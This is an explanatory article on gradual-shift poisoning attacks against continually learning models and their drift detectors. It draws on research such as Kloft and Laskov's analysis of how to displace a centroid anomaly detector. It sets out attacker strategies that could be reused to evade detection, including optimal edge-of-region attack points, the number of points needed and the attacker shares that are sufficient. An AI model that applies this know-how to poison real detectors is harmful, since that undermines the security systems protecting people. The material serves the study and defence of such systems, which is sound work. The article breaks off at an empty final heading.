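# Gradual-shift attacks on continually learning models: how slow changes in the input mislead a model without alerting its drift detector

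## Continually learning models and the detectors that watch them

A gradual-shift attack is a series of small, directed changes to the data a machine-learning model keeps learning from after its release. Each change is small enough to pass the system's checks, but together they harm the model. The target is a continual learner, a model whose parameters or stored statistics keep changing as new data arrives. Many such models run alongside a drift detector, a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when recent data, or the model's recent mistakes, differ enough from a reference. Engineers designed both to handle data that changes naturally, and most research on them does not consider attackers.

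### Why deployed models keep learning

A model that is trained once and never updated usually gets worse as the data it receives changes. *Moirae* (2026) reports tests of Android malware detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one of them, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. *DRMD* (2025) explains that developers add features to legitimate apps over time, while malware comes to resemble legitimate apps more closely. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that even subtle shifts in harmless network traffic can sharply raise the number of false positives from an intrusion detector. In industry, the instruments themselves change, as when a sensor in a chemical plant slowly wears out.

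One remedy is to update the model after every example. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle in which the model predicts an output for a new input, the true label arrives some time later, and the learning algorithm uses the input and its label to adjust the model before the next prediction. The system doesn't have to store old examples, and their influence fades as newer ones arrive.

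Periodic retraining updates the model in larger steps. The system keeps a window of the most recent examples and, at intervals, replaces the current model with a new one trained on that window. A short window lets the model follow changes quickly but leaves it with little data in quiet periods, while a long window provides more data but makes the model slower to follow changes. In this scheme, the window's length sets the learner's memory, which is the number of past examples that still influence the learner.

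Both methods need true labels, which are often scarce. *DRMD* cites one estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store, and another that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model without labels, using the inputs it receives in use. In one common form, the model guesses a label for each new input, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters as though the confident guesses were correct, so the model also learns from any confident guess that is wrong. Other forms re-estimate the averages and variances with which the model rescales its inputs. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists a closely related method, training on guessed labels or "pseudo-labels", among the ways to keep intrusion detectors current.

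A model can also be retrained only when a drift detector raises an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the options over 400 experiments. The model never changed in 80 of them and was retrained on a schedule in another 80. The other 240 used one of three drift detectors to decide when to retrain. Retraining on an alarm gave much higher accuracy than no retraining, and it took less work than the fixed schedule with only slightly lower accuracy.

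### Concept drift

These changes are generally called concept drift. Let D_t be the probability distribution that produces the data at time t. Concept drift occurs if D_t ≠ D_s for some times t and s. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, tighten this definition slightly. They draw t and s at random from the times at which observations occur, and require that D_t and D_s differ with probability greater than zero. This rules out a change too brief to produce a single sample. They also give an equivalent condition, which is that the data and their time of arrival are statistically dependent, so that knowing when a sample arrived gives some information about its content.

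The definition of concept drift does not refer to a cause. A worn sensor produces concept drift, and so does a person who feeds the system doctored readings. Honest drift is drift that no attacker caused, and the mathematics alone does not distinguish it from drift that an attacker did cause.

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels y at time t is the product of two factors, P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y|X). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses this split to name three sources of drift: a change in the first factor, in the second, or in both. A change in P_t(X), which the literature calls virtual drift, means that different inputs arrive. A change in P_t(y|X), called real drift, means that the correct label for the same input has changed.

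Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference with a reader who is looking for an apartment and wants real estate news. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the same topics stay relevant, so only P(X) changes. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday houses become relevant although the articles are the same as before. This is a change in P(y|X), and detecting it requires observing what the reader now wants, because it can't be detected from the articles alone.

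Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, the distribution switches at one moment, as when a plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. In incremental drift, it moves smoothly through intermediate stages, as when a sensor wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the new one supplies a growing share of the data. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, simulate this by drawing each example from the new distribution with probability (t − d_s)/w, where d_s is the time the drift begins and w is its width. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as the seasons do. The terms "gradual" and "incremental" are sometimes swapped. A gradual-shift attack is named for its slowness and can follow either pattern.

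### Detectors that watch the model's errors

An error-based detector reads the record of the model's mistakes. Let e_t be 1 if prediction number t was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let p0 be the error rate in normal operation. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. In the form that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) use in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, it is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p0 − δ),

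with an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold λ. The tolerance δ is the amount of extra error that the operator is prepared to ignore. While the model performs normally, each step lowers the total by δ on average, and the maximum with zero stops it from sinking below the floor and building up credit. When the error rate rises by more than δ, the average step turns positive and the total climbs.

For example, suppose p0 = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and λ = 2, so each mistake adds 0.8 and each correct prediction subtracts 0.2. The model makes one stray mistake at step 3, and its surroundings change just before step 9.

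| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

After the stray mistake, the detector's running sum returns to zero in four steps. The later mistakes come too close together for the sum to return to zero between them, and the detector raises an alarm at step 12. For an abrupt rise of Δe in the error rate, where Δe > δ, Minato and colleagues give the expected time to an alarm as roughly λ/(Δe − δ). If the error rate here jumps from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected time is about 2/0.4, or 5 predictions, and if it jumps only to 0.25, the expected time is about 40 predictions.

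Several other detectors use variations of the same idea. The Page-Hinkley test accumulates deviations in the same way but measures them from the running average, so it needs no fixed p0. DDM (Drift Detection Method) records the model's lowest error rate so far, issues a warning when the rate climbs two standard deviations above it, and declares drift at three. EDDM, a successor meant for slower changes, tracks the distance between consecutive mistakes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a version that declares drift when a statistic of that distance falls below 90% of its highest past value. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part by more than chance would plausibly explain.

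These detectors respond to whether the model still works, which is what the operator cares about. But they need labels, which can arrive late. Gama and colleagues note that in credit scoring, the lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower went bankrupt. They also miss any change that does not affect the error rate, and a continual learner's updates alter the error record that the detectors monitor.

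### Detectors that compare two windows of data

A distribution-based detector compares samples of the data without using the model's mistakes, so it can run without labels. It usually compares a reference window of past data with a window of the most recent data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop that applies a statistical test to each pair of windows and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

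A fixed reference window always holds the same early data, a growing one holds everything seen so far, and a sliding one follows the stream at a set distance behind the present. A detector with a fixed reference therefore measures how far the data have moved since the start, while one with a sliding reference measures only recent movement.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the classical way to compare two samples of a single quantity. For every value x, it computes the fraction of each sample that is no larger than x, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. For example, if a pressure sensor gave the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the reference window and 3, 4, 5 and 6 in the recent one, half of the reference readings and none of the recent ones are at or below x = 2. The gap there is 0.5, and no other x gives a larger one. With four readings in each window, chance alone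 produces a gap at least that large about 77% of the time. With a hundred readings in each, it does so less than one time in a billion. Larger windows therefore let the test detect smaller changes.

Data with many features need something more, because the usual practice of running the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature separately misses changes in how the features vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole data points. Formally it is the largest difference in average value, between the two distributions, that any function f from a class of bounded size can produce:

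MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of |E_P f(X) − E_Q f(X)|.

In practice, the detector avoids searching through the functions by using a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two points, typically close to 1 for near-identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. It adds the average similarity within the reference window to the average within the recent window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between points in different windows. The result estimates the square of the MMD. If both windows come from the same distribution, points are about as similar to those in the other window as to those in their own, so the estimate is near zero. To judge whether the estimate is large, the detector shuffles the points between the windows many times, recomputes the estimate after each shuffle and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

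According to *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), intrusion-detection systems use both tests to raise alarms or trigger retraining. The paper also reports that better monitors of this type did not improve the decision whether to put an updated model into service, because a change in the data is not the same as a decline in the model's performance.

A benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues shows that a detector that ignores labels can perform poorly when the labels change but the inputs don't. They ran 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they had injected known, non-adversarial drifts. ABCD(X), which reads only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when they abruptly reordered the features. When they relabelled one class and left the inputs unchanged, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14.

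### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A detector can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm), missing a real change, or raising the alarm late. Adjusting it to reduce one of these failures tends to worsen another. In the CUSUM example above, the stray mistake at step 3 would have set off a false alarm with a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 1.5 would have detected the real change two steps sooner, and a threshold of 3 would not have detected it by step 12.

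Minato and colleagues note that the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold λ, whereas the delay in detecting a given jump grows only in proportion to λ. Operators therefore have good reason to set the threshold high, but a high threshold delays the detection of small changes most. With the numbers used above, raising λ by 1 delays the alarm by 2.5 predictions if the error rate has jumped by 0.5, and by 50 predictions if it has jumped by 0.12.

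Repeated testing creates the same problem for distribution-based detectors. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a system runs it once a day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred days is 63%. Missed detections are harder to control. In the journal version of their survey, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out that a hundred samples are enough to reveal drift in some streams, while ten thousand are too few in others because the effect is so small. They concentrate on limiting false alarms, and reason that a missed drift may matter less when it is very mild. That reasoning is sensible for natural drift, but it is a poor guide if someone arranges many mild drifts in the same direction.

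The scoring rule also affects how well a detector appears to handle slow changes, which Cerqueira and colleagues found harder to detect than abrupt ones. They count an alarm as correct if it comes at any time between the start of the drift and the end of a grace period after the drift is complete. A detector can therefore be scored as successful even if it raises the alarm when a slow change is nearly over and the model has already adapted to most of it.

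### Poisoning and evasion

Security researchers distinguish two ways to attack a model through its data. Evasion means crafting an input that the model misjudges, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might misspell a suspicious word to get one message past a filter. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which the model learns. If the spammer can get messages labelled "legitimate" into the filter's training data, the filter itself changes and will misjudge the spammer's future messages.

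For a model that never learns after its release, the two attacks happen at different times and usually require different access. In continual learning, the same input can serve both attacks, because the model may later train on the inputs it makes predictions on. Test-time adaptation has no separate training set, so an attacker only needs to send inputs.

A drift alarm does not necessarily protect the model. In Khan and Sadaoui's general scheme for error-based detectors, an alarm makes the classifier retrain on its window of recent data. Retraining is the right response to natural drift, but not if an attacker supplied the data in that window.

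## What a gradual-shift attack is

An attack on a continual learner is a gradual-shift attack if it meets four conditions:

1. The victim learns from data that the attacker can influence.
2. Each change to the data is small enough to pass the system's checks.
3. The changes share a direction.
4. The harm comes from their sum.

A simple anomaly detector illustrates all four. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a detector that stores the average c of past data and accepts a new point x as normal if x lies within a distance r of c. In one version, each accepted point then pulls the average towards itself by the rule

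c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

where n sets the learner's memory. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A outside the normal region, and can only add data. The most effective single step is to send a point on the edge of the region, in the direction of A.

Suppose that r = 1, n = 100, A lies 1.5 from the average, and nobody else is sending data. Each point on the edge moves the average by 0.01. After 50 of them, A is only 1 away and the detector accepts it. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement,

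D_i = (c_i − c_0)·a / r,

where c_0 is the average at the start, c_i is the average after i steps, and a is a vector of length one pointing from c_0 towards A. In this example the displacement reaches 0.5. The order of the points matters, because the fiftieth lies 1.49 from the original average and the detector would have rejected it if it had arrived first.

The same method works on systems that few people would describe as machine learning. A network coordinate system gives each computer in a network a position on a virtual map, where the distance between two computers predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Each computer keeps correcting its position using reports from its peers. In older attacks, malicious peers reported random positions, or the same false position every time, and researchers responded with filters that reject implausible reports. In *The Frog-Boiling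 Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues instead sent reports that were only slightly false and always pushed in the same direction. What they call "consistent, believable lies" add up instead of cancelling out, as random lies tend to. They argue that the attack should work on any network coordinate system, because the coordinates have to follow real changes in network conditions.

"Gradual" here means that each step is small compared with what the checks tolerate. The attack can still be quick. The computers in this experiment updated their positions every 10 seconds, so there were 720 update intervals in two hours.

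### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

Published attacks differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. Kloft and Laskov's attacker knows the algorithm and the exact state of the model at every moment. They argue that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and that an attacker who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can train nearly the same model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) goes further and gives the attacker the entire data stream in advance, in order, along with any defences. No real attacker has that, so its results are best read as a worst case. At the other extreme, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) gives the attacker 10% of the victim's original training data. The attacker builds substitute models and attacks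 those, hoping the same attack will work on the real one. In a slow attack, the most important thing to know is how much change the checks tolerate, because larger changes set off an alarm and needlessly small ones waste time.

Most attackers control only part of the data. If the attacker's share is ν, the learner receives data from the mixture

D_t = (1 − ν)H_t + νQ_t,

where H_t is the distribution of honest data at time t and Q_t is a distribution that the attacker chooses. A gradual-shift attacker can move Q_t a little at a time, slowly raise ν, or do both. In the example above ν was 1, and Kloft and Laskov also analyse attackers with a limited share. For data that doesn't arrive as a stream, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that even a small share can be enough. As Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, recount, an attacker with arbitrary control over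 a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably getting its error rate down to ε. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the examples.

The type of control an attacker has matters as well as the amount. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* observes that an attacker usually can't reach an existing training database but can supply new data, for example to the public repositories from which security companies collect malware. Wang and Chaudhuri assume a more powerful attacker, who can rewrite up to K examples that honest sources put into the stream.

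Some attackers can also choose the labels, for example when a mail filter treats its users' "not spam" clicks as correct labels. Where experts label the data by hand, the attacker has to work with correct labels. Yang and colleagues assume this, and their attacker adds a chosen pattern to harmless programs, which analysts then correctly label harmless. Kloft and Laskov's detector and models that use test-time adaptation need no outside labels, so an attacker can influence what they learn without controlling any labels.

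The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to open one blind spot for later use. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classify attacks by their effect and by whether they target particular inputs. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Either kind can target a few particular inputs or be indiscriminate. Kloft and Laskov's attack is a targeted integrity attack because the attacker wants one point accepted.

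Wang and Chaudhuri add a distinction based on when the harm counts. Let w_t be the model's parameters at time t and f(w_t) the harm they do. An attacker may care only about the final model, f(w_T), or about the total harm over the whole period, Σ f(w_t). Someone preparing a blind spot cares about the final model, and benefits if the model performs well on everything else in the meantime, because an error-based detector then has no rise in errors to detect. General degradation eventually raises the recorded error rate, provided that true labels arrive.

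### Where the name comes from

In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues use the terms "causative" and "exploratory" for attacks that correspond closely to poisoning and evasion. In a short passage on online learning, they point out that an adversary can try to shape how a model changes over time, and warn that gradual causative attacks may be difficult to detect.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that watches for unusual traffic volumes in a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in normal traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic along a route that it plans to flood later, so the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. In the "Boiling Frog" version, the attacker increases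 the junk traffic slowly over several weeks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared schedules in which the junk traffic grows by 1% to 15% a week. The slower schedules took longer to work but were stealthier.

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues presented the first version of the "frog-boiling" paper at a security conference in September 2009. The name refers to the popular story that a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water that heats up slowly. The later version of the paper lists similar attacks going back to work by Denning in 1987. One of these, by Wagner and Soto in 2002, would not qualify as a gradual-shift attack, because it disguises an intrusion as normal activity and leaves the detector unchanged. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 survey classes it as exploratory for this reason.

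### How it differs from related attacks

A gradual-shift attack does harm through the sum of its changes, and their order matters because each step makes the next one acceptable. A single evasive input involves no such accumulation. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset delivers all the corrupted data before training begins. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The order of those messages makes no difference, because SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

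Wang and Chaudhuri also found that order matters when a model learns from a stream, because changing one example affects every later version of the model. But they did not test a slow attack or run a drift detector. Their only check was a fixed range of permitted values, and the attacker could move an example across that whole range in a single step.

Damage can also build up over time from a single change. Some continual learners keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they train on again at every update to avoid forgetting them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that if an attacker flips the label of one stored example, the damage compounds as the model keeps training on it. This is ordinary poisoning rather than a gradual-shift attack, because the attacker makes only one change.

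A backdoor makes a model give the answer an attacker wants when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. The model works normally on other inputs. "Gradual-shift" describes how an attack proceeds rather than what it installs, so an attacker who built up a backdoor in many small steps would be carrying out both kinds of attack.

Yang and colleagues tested a backdoor with a drift detector running, but the attack involved a single round of retraining, so it was not gradual. The victim retrained on the samples that the detector ranked as most drifted, so the poisoned programs had to rank high to get into the training data. The attacker had to avoid notice only afterwards, when using the trigger on real malware. In most of the experiments, this meant keeping the malware out of the 500 samples that the detector ranked highest and passed to a human analyst.

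"Adversarial drift" usually means something different from a gradual-shift attack. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) use the term in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* for drift that attackers cause by altering their own malicious samples to get past the current model. The attackers send probes, see which ones the model accepts, and produce more like them.

The direction of such drift depends on the model. In Sethi and Kantardzic's toy example, legitimate samples have the feature values (1, 1) and malicious ones have (0, 0). If the model uses only the first feature, an attacker can evade detection with (1, 0). If it uses both, the attacker may have to send (1, 1), which is indistinguishable from a legitimate sample.

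A gradual-shift attack does its harm through the model's updates, so it would fail if the operator stopped updating the model. Adversarial drift would then do at least as much damage as before, because the model could no longer adapt to it. Sethi and Kantardzic propose responding to adversarial drift by retraining the model, after checking some labelled samples to confirm the drift.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses a similar term, "adversarial concept drift", for poisoned data that imitates a drift or slows the model's adaptation to a real one. An attacker who fakes a drift wants the model to adapt when it shouldn't, and may trigger the drift detector on purpose, whereas a gradual-shift attacker needs to avoid triggering it.

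### Hard cases

Spammers constantly reword their messages to get past filters, and many filters retrain on the mail they receive. The spammers therefore influence the training data, and each rewording may be small. This is usually not a gradual-shift attack, because the harm comes from each message reaching an inbox, not from the accumulated changes. A message would do the same harm even if the filter never learned from it.

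Barreno and colleagues' 2010 survey describes a different spammer, who prepares the filter for a later message. This spammer first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" and then the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The two messages are identical to a filter that looks only at which words a message contains. If the filter trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may let the advertisement through. This would be a gradual-shift attack if the spammer spread it over many messages that each shifted the filter slightly.

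The two cases can overlap. If a filter treats every message it lets through as legitimate and trains on it, each spam message that gets through makes the filter more likely to accept later ones. Part of the harm then comes from the messages' combined effect on the filter, and the spammers are carrying out a gradual-shift attack even if they only wanted their messages delivered.

Honest drift can meet every part of the definition except that no attacker is influencing the data. For example, if thousands of customers slowly switch from paying by card to paying by phone, a fraud detector receives many small changes in the same direction, which together may move it a long way. Honest drift can still be harmful. If workers at a plant gradually start skipping a safety step, an anomaly detector that learns from their behaviour may come to classify a dangerous routine as normal. Korycki and Krawczyk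 also use malice to distinguish attacks from other changes, and they treat measurement errors and mislabelled examples as noise.

Another attacker sends only genuine inputs but chooses which ones to send. For example, a landlord might report real rents to a model that estimates market prices, but leave out more of the low ones each month. Choosing data counts as influencing it because the learner responds to the distribution of its data, and the landlord changes Q_t without falsifying any records. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 survey likewise describes the attacker as altering or selecting data. Checking each record for tampering would not reveal this attack. Some attacks on neural networks reuse genuine inputs in this way.

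Finally, a fast attack may go undetected because the detector doesn't monitor the data the attacker changes. For example, a detector that monitors only the inputs won't raise an alarm if someone flips the labels of an entire class overnight. This attack fails the second condition because it doesn't go undetected on account of the change being small. Spreading the change over a year would gain the attacker nothing against that detector. In a gradual-shift attack, the same total change would have set off the alarm if made all at once.

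## How far a slow attacker can move a learner

Researchers can calculate how far an attacker could move a detector that accepts every point within a distance r of a running average. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first such analysis to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. They trace the question to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Nelson and Joseph studied a detector that never discards data. Kloft and Laskov extended the work to detectors with limited memory and to attackers who supply only part of the data. Their results depend mainly on the detector's memory n and the attacker's share of the data ν.

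### The best attack point

The earlier example used attack points on the edge of the accepted region. To see why these are the best, write an attack point as x = c + b, where c is the current average. The detector accepts the point if the length of b is at most r, and the displacement then grows by

(b · a)/(nr),

where a is the vector of length one that points towards the target A. The product b · a equals the length of b times the cosine of the angle between b and a. It is largest when b has the full permitted length r and points straight at A. The best attack point is therefore x = c + ra, which adds exactly 1/n to the displacement. A point halfway to the edge would add half as much, and a point beyond the edge would add nothing.

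Taking the largest possible step each time is also the best plan for the whole attack. The accepted region moves with the average, so the attacker has a full radius available however far the average has moved.

### Unlimited and fixed memory

Nelson and Joseph's detector averages all the points it has ever accepted. If it starts with n honest points, it holds n + k points after the k-th attack point, so that point moves the average by only 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points, the displacement is

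D_i = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Solving for i gives the number of attack points needed to reach a displacement D:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

The attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance they move the learner, because each attack point the detector accepts adds to the data that later points have to outweigh.

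With a fixed memory, every attack point on the edge adds the same 1/n. The displacement is then D_i = i/n, and the effort is i = nD, which grows only in proportion to the distance. For n = 1,000, the two formulas give these numbers of attack points:

| Displacement in radii | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 105 | 649 | 1,718 | 19,086 | 147,413 |
| Fixed memory | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

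The two detectors are almost equally easy to move over short distances. The difference becomes large only when the target lies a radius or more outside the normal region.

For the detector with unlimited memory, n is the amount of data it holds when the attack begins, so the detector becomes harder to move the longer it has run. After a million honest points, moving it by one radius takes about 1.7 million attack points. If the detector instead has a fixed memory of 1,000 points, an attacker can move it by one radius with 1,000 attack points, however long it has run.

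A detector with unlimited memory also stops following honest drift. With a fixed memory of n points, if the centre of the honest data moves by v radii per point, the average moves at the same speed but stays about vn radii behind. Doubling n therefore halves the attacker's speed and doubles the lag. Kloft and Laskov describe a large n as a compromise, and the right value depends on how fast the honest data change.

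The attacker's speed also depends on which point the detector removes when a new one arrives. Kloft and Laskov's basic rule in effect removes a point located at the current average. A real system might delete a random point, which gives the same displacement on average, or the oldest one, as a sliding training window does. Deleting the oldest point also lets the attacker progress linearly, but in the long run twice as fast as under the basic rule. Once attack points fill the window, they are on average n/2 steps old, and each was one radius ahead of the detector's average when it arrived. The detector's current average is the average of these points, so it has moved one radius in n/2 steps.

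Another option is to delete the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on artificial data with n = 100, sending 500 attack points and averaging the results over ten runs. The displacement still grew linearly. With few features, it was comparable to that of a detector with unlimited memory, but with many features it grew faster than under the basic rule. When data have many features, even the closest stored point is usually far away, so replacing it moves the average a long way.

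### When honest data pull the average back

The results above assume that the attacker sends all the data. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that honest points are spread around the original centre c_0. An attack point lies one radius ahead of the average and pulls it forward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, D radii behind and pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per point is therefore

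[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

This is positive at first, shrinks as D grows, and reaches zero at D = ν/(1 − ν). At that displacement the honest data cancel the attack. The full formula for the expected displacement is

E(D_i) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν),

where i now counts all points, honest and malicious. The expression in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν).

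If the attacker supplies 5% of the points, the ceiling is about 0.053 radii. With n = 1,000, the attacker gets halfway there after about 730 points, about 36 of them malicious, and 95% of the way after about 3,150. Continuing for another year would move the learner almost no further on average.

The ceiling has a simple meaning, because ν/(1 − ν) is the number of attack points per honest point. To hold the average half a radius from its starting place, the attacker has to send one point for every two honest ones. Turned around, the formula gives the smallest share that can produce a displacement D:

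ν ≥ D/(1 + D).

A displacement of one radius takes half of all the data, and three radii take three quarters. (A sentence in Kloft and Laskov's paper states the condition for failure the wrong way round, but their formula for the smallest share is correct.)

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for unlimited memory. The comparison is a little misleading, because the protection comes from the honest data. The point at which the two pulls balance depends on the attacker's share of the data and not on n, so a detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling and approaches it more slowly. With n = 1,000 honest points at the start and a 5% attacker share, getting 95% of the way to the ceiling would take about 22,400 points with unlimited memory, compared with 3,150 with fixed memory.

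The ceiling also applies only to the average over many runs. In a single run, the random mix of points makes the displacement fluctuate. For a 5% share and n = 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance gives a long-run standard deviation of at most 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. For n = 100,000 it is at most 0.0024. An attacker who needs the detector to accept only one point could wait for a favourable fluctuation, so a short memory both speeds up the attack and weakens the guarantee. In a simulation with n = 100,000, the displacement followed the formula closely over 500,000 points.

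### Stopping the updates when honest points fail

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) depends on the detector accepting every honest point, however far the average has moved. In practice, as the accepted region shifts towards A, some honest points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the average back, and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov turn this side effect into a safeguard. The system monitors its false positive rate, which is the fraction of honest points that it rejects, and treats a rate above some limit α as a sign of attack. In their mathematical version, the detector then returns to its original average. In practice, the operator could switch off the updates. If honest data are symmetric around the original centre along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement stays below

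(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The factor (1 − α) appears because up to a fraction α of the honest points are rejected and no longer pull the average back. The term α(1 − ν) appears because the rejected points tend to lie on the side away from the target, so the average of the remaining honest points shifts slightly towards it. If α = 0, the formula reduces to ν/(1 − ν).

For an attacker with a 5% share, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, a limit of 1% raises it to 0.063, and a limit of 10% raises it to 0.17, more than three times the original. The operator therefore has to keep the limit low, but setting it too low would repeatedly stop updates needlessly.

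Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5% as a workable value after measuring the highest false positive rate that occurred during attacks with different shares. They estimated each rate from 500 honest requests they had set aside, so 0.5% is only two or three rejections. They suggest that a real system could store incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and train on it only after estimating the rate reliably.

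The researchers knew that their 500 requests were honest, but an operator outside the laboratory has to find out which of the safeguard's rejections were false alarms. Honest drift also pushes honest points out of the accepted region, so the safeguard may stop the updates when the detector most needs them. The analysis counts a stopped update as a failed attack, but stopping updates may be enough for an attacker who wants to make the detector useless.

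### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on requests to a web server at a research institute in Germany. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew a sample of 2,950. For the malicious data, they used 69 attacks based on 20 exploits, which are inputs that take advantage of a flaw in a program. The exploits came from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

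In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector stored 250 points, and each new point replaced the most similar old one. All 20 exploits got through after the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of the stored points. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the speed the formula i/n predicts. The attacker had to construct real requests, which could only approximate the ideal attack points.

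In the second experiment, they trained the detector on 1,000 requests and measured how far each exploit lay outside the accepted region. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, so the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic by the formula D/(1 + D). Fifteen of the 20 exploits required more than 13%.

They then simulated attacks for the nearest and the farthest exploit, this time using the basic update rule:

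| Exploit | Distance in radii | Predicted smallest share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate in both cases. Accounting for a false positive limit of 0.5% slightly lowers the shares below which the bound rules out success on average, to 5.0% and 14.8%. The failed attacks were below these lower thresholds too.

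Unlimited memory would hardly have helped the learner, because these distances are so short. To reach the farthest exploit, an attacker with full control needs 0.179n attack points if the learner's memory is fixed and at least 0.196n if it is unlimited, a difference of about 10%. The exponential bound gives substantial protection only against targets that look much less like normal traffic than any of these exploits did.

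Kloft and Laskov argue that sending enough requests could be impractical on a busy site. For the farthest exploit, the attacker needs about 179 requests for every 1,000 honest ones. If a site gets a million honest requests a day, that is about two a second, which many attackers could manage, although that volume might attract attention in other ways. The attacker would need only 179 requests a day on a site that gets 1,000 honest ones.

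The experiments simulated a gradual attack but included no separate drift detector. The only checks were the accepted region and, in the tests of the safeguard, the false positive rate. The experiments therefore confirm how fast the average moves, but they don't show whether a detector comparing old and new traffic would have raised an alarm first.

### Where the assumptions fail

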